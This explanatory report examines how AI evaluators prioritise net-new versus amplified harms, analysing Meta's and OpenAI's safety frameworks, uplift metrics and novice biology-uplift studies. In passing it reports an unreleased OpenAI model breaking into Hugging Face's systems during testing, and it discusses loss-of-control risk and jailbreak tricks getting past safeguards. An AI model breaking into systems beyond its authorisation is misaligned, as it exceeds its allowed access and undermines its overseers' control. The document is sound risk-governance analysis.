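# Net-New Harm or Amplified Harm: How AI Evaluators Choose Which Risks to Test

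## What the distinction means and how harm is counted

AI evaluators test AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious damage. Some work for the companies that build the models, others for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or for independent research groups. None of them can test for everything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that an experiment with human subjects can take months to plan, run and analyse. New models arrive faster than that. So evaluators pick a few risk domains, which are broad areas of possible harm that they test as a unit, such as biological weapons or cyberattack.

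Suppose a team has money to test one more domain and must choose between online crime and biological attack. In 2025 people filed more than a million complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). AI had some link to 22,364 of those complaints, which accounted for $893 million of the losses. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts bioterrorism at about one incident a year, and many of these incidents are hoaxes or threats. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known recent case, killed five people. AI makes online fraud cheaper to commit, and it might also allow people to make a biological weapon who could never have made one otherwise.

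One rule for choosing which risks to test ranks net-new harm above amplification. Net-new harm is harm that could not happen without AI, or not by that actor, at that scale or for that cost. Amplification is an increase in the number, speed, success or reach of harms that already occur. Meta and OpenAI have each written a version of the rule into a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which capabilities it tests and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Other evaluators reject or ignore the rule.

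### Three ways a threat can change

The distinction is older than today's models. In their survey *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted three changes in the threats that people and states face.

- **Existing threats expand.** When software does work that once took skilled labour, more people can afford an attack, each of them can repeat it more often, and victims who were not worth the trouble become worth it. The authors' example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague.
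- **New threats appear.** AI can do things that no person can, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a large swarm, or that few people can, such as imitating a stranger's voice. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own: a few altered pixels can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign.
- **The typical character of threats changes.** Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Automation loosens that trade-off, so the authors expected attacks to become more effective and more finely targeted. They also expected them to be harder to trace.

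Brundage and colleagues classified individual attacks, rather than whole domains, as expanded or novel threats, and found both kinds in each of digital, physical and political security. Their main example is hard to classify. They list spear phishing as an expanded threat, but add that AI might let attackers do it en masse, "in a manner that is currently infeasible". Mass spear phishing is a net-new harm if unprecedented scale counts as new, but an amplified harm if only an unprecedented kind of attack counts. Much of the later disagreement about particular domains starts from this ambiguity.

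### Uplift, baselines and marginal risk

Uplift is the ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what other available tools provide. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a task with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it with a chatbot as well, the chatbot has tripled the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues propose exactly this ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main measure of harmful uplift:

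$$U = \frac{\text{human with AI}}{\text{human alone}}$$

When nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. The paper treats this as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This rule puts net-new harm first, which creates two problems. First, a rise in the success rate from 0 to 1% raises the flag, while a rise from 20% to 80% gives a ratio of only 4, though it produces far more capable attackers. Second, finding no successes in a small experiment is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If the true unaided success rate were 14%, an experiment with 20 volunteers would still record no successes about one time in twenty.

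The baseline is the state of the world against which evaluators measure uplift. A model may look alarming compared with a search engine but provide no uplift over a rival's model released a month earlier. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines: unaided human performance, the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have not settled on one.

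Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the baseline that would exist without it. If fraudsters would steal $50 million a year without a model and $60 million with it, the marginal risk is $10 million. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

The idea of marginal risk gives new harms no priority over existing ones. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies the term to threats that AI has "either introduced or amplified". It does matter whether evaluators count the increase in relative or absolute terms. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) insist on absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A ratio such as U hides that difference. It measures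 ability, so evaluators still have to ask how many people would use that ability and with what consequences.

Two more terms describe who gains. Raising the floor means giving low-skilled actors abilities that skilled ones already have, as when a chatbot explains a laboratory method to someone with no training. Raising the ceiling means letting the most skilled actors do what nobody could do before, as when a specialist uses design software to make a pathogen worse than any in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws this contrast for biology, arguing that language models mainly widen access to existing capabilities, while biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data, mainly extend what experts can achieve. Together, they could make the new expert capabilities available to many more people.

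A raised ceiling is net-new harm under any interpretation. A raised floor is harder to classify because the ability is new to the novice, but the attack is old and only the number of potential perpetrators has grown.

### Attempts, success and damage

To compare domains at all, an evaluator needs a common measure. Risk analysts generally use expected harm, the average harm per year that one would see over a very long run:

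$$\text{expected annual harm} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses these three factors but splits the first into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. It estimates the product of the factors with little or no AI, estimates it again with AI, and takes the difference. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to a set of cyberattack scenarios.

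Because the factors multiply, modest amplification of each can greatly increase harm. If AI doubles the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per victim, harm rises eightfold. For a net-new harm, at least one factor is zero without AI, so all the expected harm that results when AI raises it above zero is marginal harm.

Every number in this example is invented. Fraudsters make a million attempts a year at a common crime, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $5,000. AI then triples the attempts and changes nothing else. Separately, two groups a year want to cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion. They have no chance without AI and some chance with it, but nobody knows how large.

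| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common crime, no AI | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Common crime, with AI | 3,000,000 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $150 million |
| Catastrophe, no AI | 2 | 0 | $100 billion | 0 |
| Catastrophe, with AI, low guess | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $20 million |
| Catastrophe, with AI, middle guess | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $200 million |
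| Catastrophe, with AI, high guess | 2 | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

AI adds $100 million a year to the harm from the common crime. For the catastrophe, it adds $20 million on the low guess of the chance of success, $200 million on the middle guess and $2 billion on the high guess. The two domains tie when that chance is 1 in 2,000, so their ranking depends on the number the evaluator knows least about.

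Waiting for data would not help much. At two attempts a year, the chance of seeing no successes in fifty years is 99% if the low guess is right and 90% if the middle guess is right. Fifty years without a success would therefore do little to show which guess is right, even though the two guesses rank the domains in opposite order. The number of attempts is also uncertain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports estimates of real biological crimes and terrorism that differ tenfold, from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, and this is the only factor with a historical record.

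Averaging the three guesses doesn't settle the ranking either. With equal weights, the catastrophe adds $740 million a year, which puts it well ahead, but nine tenths of that sum comes from the high guess. Anyone who thinks the high guess is absurd will get a different ranking. Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges instead of single figures and run simulations over them, which at least shows where experts disagree.

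The estimate for the common crime is also uncertain, though less so. If the average loss were half or double the assumed figure, AI's contribution would be $50 million or $200 million. It is harder to establish how much of the loss AI caused. The FBI's $893 million is the total lost in cases with a link to AI, and some of those victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway. Other victims never report their losses or never learn that AI was involved.

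Measured by expected harm, a thousand separate deaths are also as bad as one disaster that kills a thousand, but some regulators treat the single disaster as worse. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is a hundred times stricter for an accident that kills 100. An evaluator who shares that aversion will give the catastrophe more weight than it has in the table.

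The largest risk and the most useful test may be in different domains. A test is worth running when its result could change a decision. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the biggest uncertainties and focusing evaluations on them. In the invented example, that means testing for the catastrophe, even for someone who leans towards the low guess. But an experiment with volunteers can only narrow the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed, and can't measure how many people will try.

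### Why evaluators disagree about priorities

Those who put new harms first start from society's lack of experience with them. Banks, police forces and email providers have fought fraud for decades, and when losses climb they notice and adjust. Nobody can learn in this way from a route to mass harm that has never been used, and defences against it may not exist yet. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* makes the fullest case for treating such risks separately. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The paper reserves safety frameworks for harms that are severe, have a credible pathway, go beyond what existing tools allow, and could be instantaneous or irreversible. Developers may get no warning of such harms and no time to respond. Koessler and colleagues likewise favour a wider margin of safety where damage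 is irreversible.

A danger can be real even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably what it would do. The comparison is somewhat generous, since physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands how a would-be terrorist works with a chatbot, but the principle still holds.

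People who would give amplified harms at least as much weight as net-new harms argue first that amplified harms already have victims. Bommasani and colleagues report clear and established evidence for harms including scams and sexual abuse imagery, while they describe the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attack as unclear but growing. Small changes matter because the totals are so large. A 1% rise in the losses reported to the FBI would be about $209 million a year. Frequent incidents also let evaluators check their predictions. If they predict a tenfold increase in fraud and losses stay flat, they can correct their model, but they can't check a forecast about a once-in-a-millennium attack this way.

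Koessler and colleagues supply another argument for this side, although they are not defending it. They found that, as of 2024, companies setting their thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and much less how likely that was. Estimates in common units, such as deaths or dollars, would let a company allocate its safety effort consistently across domains. Koessler and colleagues also warn against neglecting harms that are hard to measure in such units, such as disinformation and discrimination. Abuse imagery raises the same problem, because a dollar figure leaves out most of what the victim suffers.

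The two camps also disagree about how much it matters when a safety framework leaves out a domain. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers have other policies for other risks, so a harm missing from the framework may still be managed. This is fair up to a point, but developers make their commitments to pause a release or halt further development in the frameworks, and a harm outside them does not ordinarily trigger either.

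## The "net new" test at Meta and OpenAI

Meta wrote the rule down first, in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). In May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made around a summit in Seoul. It published the framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the deadline for meeting those commitments. Meta started by listing catastrophic outcomes. It then wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might use an AI model to cause each one, and planned to test whether its models would make those scenarios possible.

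To make the list, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic and net new, and its harm had to be instantaneous or irremediable. An outcome was plausible if Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. Harm was instantaneous or irremediable if people would feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Six outcomes made the list, three involving chemical or biological weapons and three under cybersecurity, one of which was large-scale fraud.

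OpenAI adopted the idea ten weeks later in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and credited Meta's criteria in a footnote. It added a fifth criterion, that the risk must be measurable, and defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A domain that creates a risk meeting all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, for which OpenAI tests its major new models and prepares safeguards. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. Domains that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, such as nuclear weapons, become Research Categories, where OpenAI studies the threat and works on tests. Persuasion, which the first version tracked, is in neither group.

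### The wording

OpenAI considers an outcome net new if it "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The test depends mostly on the words "as described", which OpenAI explains in brackets as "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

Each of these qualifiers adds a way for an old harm to count as new. A fraudster can telephone fifty people in a day but not fifty million, so the larger campaign could be net new by scale. A state laboratory can make a nerve agent but an amateur can't, so an amateur's nerve agent could be net new by actor. A rich gang could hire forty hackers for a year, but if a teenager could get the same work done for a few hundred dollars, that would be net new by cost.

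Meta revised its definition in April 2026, when it replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The three versions look almost identical but differ in how they introduce the qualifiers and in what attackers are assumed to have already.

| Version | Word before the qualifiers | What attackers have without the new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | "i.e." | Existing tools and resources |
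| OpenAI, April 2025 | "including" | Existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021, but no frontier AI |
| Meta, April 2026 | "e.g." | Existing tools and resources, but no general-purpose AI |

Taken literally, "i.e." means that only scale, actor and cost count. But Meta's 2025 cyber scenarios also count time, since they describe attacks that cost much less than black-market services or take little time. The "e.g." used in 2026 fits Meta's practice better, but it also lets evaluators add any other feature to the list.

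Meta's first version also left AI in the baseline. Once any company had released a model that made an outcome possible, that model would have counted as an existing tool, and the outcome would no longer have been net new. A strict reader could then have removed biological weapons from the list just as they became easier to make. Both later versions fix this problem.

### One attack, three descriptions

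The phrase "as described" is a problem because evaluators write the descriptions, and the test's result depends on them. Ransomware, for example, is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and an evaluator could describe its use against hospitals in at least three ways.

| Description of the outcome | Possible without frontier AI? | Net new? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group locks a hospital's files | Yes, criminals have done it for years | No |
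| A person with no technical skill does the same | Only with rented tools or hired help | Arguable |
| One person does it to a thousand hospitals in a week for $10,000 | Almost certainly not | Yes |

Whether the unskilled attacker achieves a net new outcome depends on what counts as a resource. Criminals rent out ransomware and sell stolen passwords, so an unskilled person with enough money could have carried out the attack without AI. Meta's 2025 scenarios use the price of black-market services as their benchmark, which suggests that hired help counts and that this outcome is not new. If the description adds that the attacker can't afford to hire anyone, the outcome is net new.

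Even the thousand-hospital scenario has a partial precedent. In 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself, disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts within days. An evaluator who still wanted to call the outcome net new could add details to the scenario, such as the attacker breaking into each hospital separately and negotiating each ransom.

Adding detail works in general, for a reason that a little set notation makes clear. Let $F_0$ be the set of outcomes that attackers can bring about without frontier AI, and $F_1$ the set they can bring about with it. Each outcome includes its scale, its perpetrator and its cost. A description $D$ covers some set of outcomes, and it is net new when

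$$D \cap F_0 = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad D \cap F_1 \neq \varnothing$$

A description passes the test if nothing that fits it was possible without AI and something that fits it is possible with AI. Every extra detail shrinks $D$, which makes an overlap with $F_0$ less likely. So if AI adds anything to what attackers can do, some description will pass. For example, if AI cuts the cost of an attack from $10,000 to $9,000, the attack itself is not net new, but carrying it out for $9,000 is.

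The qualifiers fit less easily when AI makes an already possible attack more likely to succeed. If AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 40%, an evaluator can count the change only by restating it as more successes from the same effort (scale) or less money spent per success (cost).

### What the other criteria do

OpenAI's severity criterion limits this trick. The outcome must be severe under the same narrow description that makes it new, and saving a criminal $1,000 is not severe. A single ransomware attack on a hospital would almost never reach OpenAI's threshold, whoever carried it out. A thousand such attacks would reach it if two people died or suffered grave injury at each hospital, or if the average loss per attack was $200 million.

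But evaluators who focus on severity also look for large totals, which the scale qualifier lets them reach by adding up small harms. Neither company says whether an outcome is one attack, a week of attacks or a decade of them. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable settles some of these cases. A thousand attacks on hospitals in one week would leave no time to react, but hospitals could improve their defences if the attacks were spread over ten years. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually, and it handles those through other safety processes.

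The net-new criterion excludes none of the harms that AI systems cause themselves. Meta's 2026 framework adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Without AI, nobody could lose control of an AI system, so every such outcome is net new however it is described. The same is true of self-improvement, which OpenAI singles out as a net-new risk.

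The criterion matters most for old crimes and old weapons, where the companies have to judge what attackers could not have done without AI. Meta bases its judgments on threat-modelling exercises, in which its staff and outside experts work through how an attack might unfold. It admits that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and how soon. Neither company explains why it judged each outcome to be beyond the reach of existing tools, so an outsider can't check which description the experts had in mind or how close they thought the decision was.

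### High, Critical and two uses of "new"

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each domain it tracks. A model reaches High when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to that harm. It reaches Critical when it poses a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent".

OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and it committed to halt further development of any such model until it had.

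| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
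| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

This seems inconsistent. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it contains a net-new risk, but a model reaches High by increasing a risk that already exists. If "new" meant the same thing in both places, the criterion would exclude the harms that High describes.

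The criterion and the thresholds are consistent if the criterion is about outcomes and the thresholds are about routes to them. A novice who makes a known nerve agent with a chatbot's help follows an old route, but the outcome is net new because no novice could have reached it before. OpenAI's description of High in biology and chemistry closely matches this case, since it involves novices carrying out known threats, making attacks more likely and more frequent. In cybersecurity, the danger at High is a greater volume of existing attacks, which is new only in scale.

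OpenAI's wording also supports a different explanation. A domain qualifies if it creates "a risk" that meets the five criteria, so one net-new risk is enough to qualify the whole domain. On this view, OpenAI tracks cybersecurity because of what could happen at Critical, and High serves as a warning that Critical is approaching. OpenAI treats High the same way in self-improvement, describing it as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety work that Critical will require.

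Either explanation makes sense of the text, but each creates a problem. If a greater volume of attacks is enough to make hacking net new, a greater volume of scams makes fraud net new too, and any reason for leaving fraud out has to come from the other criteria. If one extraordinary risk is enough to bring in a whole domain, OpenAI tests for growth in ordinary hacking because hacking could also cause a catastrophe, but would not test for similar growth in a crime that couldn't. Coverage would then depend partly on where evaluators draw the boundaries between domains, since email fraud could fall under cybersecurity or stand alone.

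Critical also does not always involve a new kind of attack. A model would reach it by making a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help, and only the lack of human involvement would be new. Skilled human teams already find and exploit unknown software flaws, so a model that did this across many well-defended systems would be new in its breadth and independence. Whether a threat is "qualitatively new" therefore depends on how it is described, just as it does for "net new". The two thresholds still mark a real difference in danger, but that difference is more a matter of degree than OpenAI's definitions suggest.

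### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta had a similar problem with its thresholds and addressed it in 2026 by changing a phrase. Under the 2025 framework, a model was Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta explained as meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model was High if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out.

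Few models could ever have met the Critical standard. Suppose that two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and that either model would let a small group make a biological weapon. The group could carry out the attack without Meta's model by using the other one, and vice versa, so neither model uniquely enables the attack, as the Critical standard requires. As written, Meta's definition of High wouldn't cover its model either, because the model does enable someone to carry out the scenario. Meta would presumably have rated it High anyway, but its definitions didn't cover one of the most worrying cases.

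Lawyers know this problem from a textbook case in which two separate fires merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so a court that asked only whether it would have survived without a given fire would hold nobody liable. Courts have dealt with such cases by asking whether each fire was a substantial or material factor in the damage.

Meta's new standard is close to the courts' solution. Since April 2026, Meta has rated a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could contribute that much. Meta's change log includes the new wording but no reason for it.

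The new standard is also easier to test. To show that a model uniquely enables an attack, evaluators would have to rule out every rival model, every other tool and every expert for hire, and a competitor's later release could overturn their finding. They can estimate whether a model contributes substantially by looking largely at what the model itself can do. For the first two of its cyber outcomes, Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles. A model with at least a 75% chance of solving at least one type of puzzle within ten attempts gets a provisional High rating, and Meta won't deploy it without running harder tests. The High rating stands if, for example, the model can break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

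Meta kept parts of its old approach. Its net-new criterion still requires that the outcome be out of reach without general-purpose AI, although Meta now applies this test to AI as a whole rather than to each model. A model can also still be rated Critical if it would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. When Meta runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, the comparison group may use existing AI models. A model no better than its rivals could therefore still look harmless in such a study.

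Meta lowered the threshold for a response but also made the response less strict. Its instruction for a Critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the labels imply, because the 2025 framework already let Meta continue if it could reduce the risk enough. Much now depends on how large a reduction Meta requires. Its illustrative minimum for biology is 80% refusals or safe answers on a test of dangerous questions, and 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore meet the second minimum while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the questions asked with those tricks.

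Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework and called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the rules for when Meta must act, but it is harder to defend for the rules on what Meta must then do.

### Objections and the case for a narrow scope

Critics say the frameworks leave out some risks and define the rest too loosely. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI covers only threats that it has named, can measure and has found to meet all five criteria. This excludes any danger that nobody has thought of. Meta concedes that its own framework has the same weakness, since there may always be "unknown unknowns".

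This objection is especially strong against a rule that gives priority to new harms. An outcome that has never happened has no record to study, so evaluators must imagine it in enough detail to trace its causes and build a test. Harms that are easy to picture, such as a novice following a recipe for a known pathogen, will meet the criteria sooner than stranger ones. OpenAI's Research Categories reduce the problem by including threats that are only partly understood, but someone must still think of a threat before it can be included.

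Vagueness is another complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, describes OpenAI's standard for High safeguards as "super vague". The standard requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but according to the commentary, it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Meta's first version for giving no details of how the company would assess risk. Meta had partly admitted this, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to provide firm numerical measures of uplift and that senior staff would make the final judgment.

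The companies' main defence is that a framework has to be narrow to be useful. Meta said in 2025 that it wanted to concentrate on urgent outcomes and avoid "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". OpenAI presented the five criteria in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of version 2, as a way to identify the capabilities it most needs to prepare for in advance. It can learn about existing risks from past deployments, but it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. The Frontier Model Forum, whose four conditions for a safety framework closely resemble Meta's, likewise bases its argument on the lack of warning before such harms.

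The argument about warning time is strong for an engineered pandemic, which could spread around the world before anyone understood what had gone wrong. It is weaker for some of the harms that the companies track. If AI lets criminals carry out many more attacks of the kinds they already commit, insurers, police forces and security firms will probably notice the increase, as banks do with fraud. The need for advance warning therefore justifies the criterion about instantaneous or irremediable harm better than it justifies the net-new criterion, because whether a harm is new does not determine how much time people have to respond.

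A better reason for the net-new criterion is that it keeps developers from spending scarce testing time on information anyone could find in a library. But a company could do the same by measuring how much its model adds to each risk, without first deciding which domains are new.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed likely to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI added the five criteria later, in April 2025.

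OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite concern safeguards more than scope. It wants the framework to bring together monitoring, security and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) across training as well as deployment. The 2025 version concentrates on what must happen before a release, but the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. OpenAI's statement does not mention the net-new criterion.

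OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first Critical model under the existing framework and linked to the 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal use and external release. The net-new criterion therefore seems to still apply, though OpenAI has neither reaffirmed nor withdrawn it.

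OpenAI no longer uses this criterion alone to choose which risks it assesses. In May 2026 the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the governance framework takes its definition of systemic risk from the two laws, and so it covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track.

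## Help for novices seeking biological weapons

The standard example of raising the floor is a person with little scientific training who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. States have already produced such weapons, and scientists have published research on the pathogens for decades, but AI might change who can make the weapons.

The large developers agree that they should test whether their models help novices seeking biological weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six companies' safety frameworks and found slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The companies differed on who those people are and what to compare the model's help with.

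| Developer, May 2025 | Who receives the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic education in science or engineering | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research and tools |
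| Microsoft | An actor with low skill | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |

A "novice" often has some technical education. No company defines how much help is significant, so each is left to judge its own models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

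### Why an old weapon can count as new harm

OpenAI's definition counts a novice's copy of a known weapon as net new because of who makes it. Cheaper scams also bring in new perpetrators, but the case for treating biology differently is that very few people may be both willing and able to make a biological weapon.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they had the skills to make it, and that 30,000 people have those skills. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.03. If AI gave the same skills to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30. AI has only multiplied the number of capable people, which is amplification in the ordinary sense. But the expected number of attackers has risen from far below one to well above one, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Fraud is different because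 it had plenty of capable perpetrators before AI, and no ordinary scam does comparable damage.

The example assumes that novices are as willing as experts and that only a lack of skill stops them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone who wants to kill many people may prefer a gun or a bomb, and someone patient enough to learn laboratory work may be unusual in other ways.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives reasons for the priority that don't depend on novelty. The company argues that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack matters because a pandemic could do enormous damage, defences are hard to build and there may be no early warning. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its analysis for now because access to materials is a bigger constraint on them than knowledge. Helping novices should matter most where a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle,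 and researchers disagree about how far that is true of biology.

### Four kinds of help

An AI model could help a novice find information, turn it into a plan, work out why an experiment failed, or carry out the physical work. Help with the physical work is the hardest to provide through a screen, because much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

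Early studies mostly tested information and planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the debate to a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. In later controlled studies, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant benefit over the internet alone, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. On such evidence, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. It added that information alone cannot cause harm, because someone must also make and release a physical agent.

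Models have since become much better at troubleshooting. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a test in which a model outperformed 94% of the experts at diagnosing problems with virology procedures, but the report still calls the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". A model that beats experts on a test may be of little use to a novice who can't describe the problem or recognise a bad answer.

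### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on work, a randomised trial of 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

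Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Five of the 76 people who had the internet but no AI did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On one of those tasks, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

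Nine successes in total are too few to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

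AI probably helped a little, but less than most people expected, including the participants. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

Five people in this trial completed the central tasks without AI. The unaided success rate on this simplified, harmless substitute was low but above zero, so the result would not trigger Vaccaro and colleagues' "novel-capability flag". Anyone who calls a novice's biological weapon net new has to assume that the real project is much harder than the substitute. That is plausible, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

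### Questions answered at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task under one condition.

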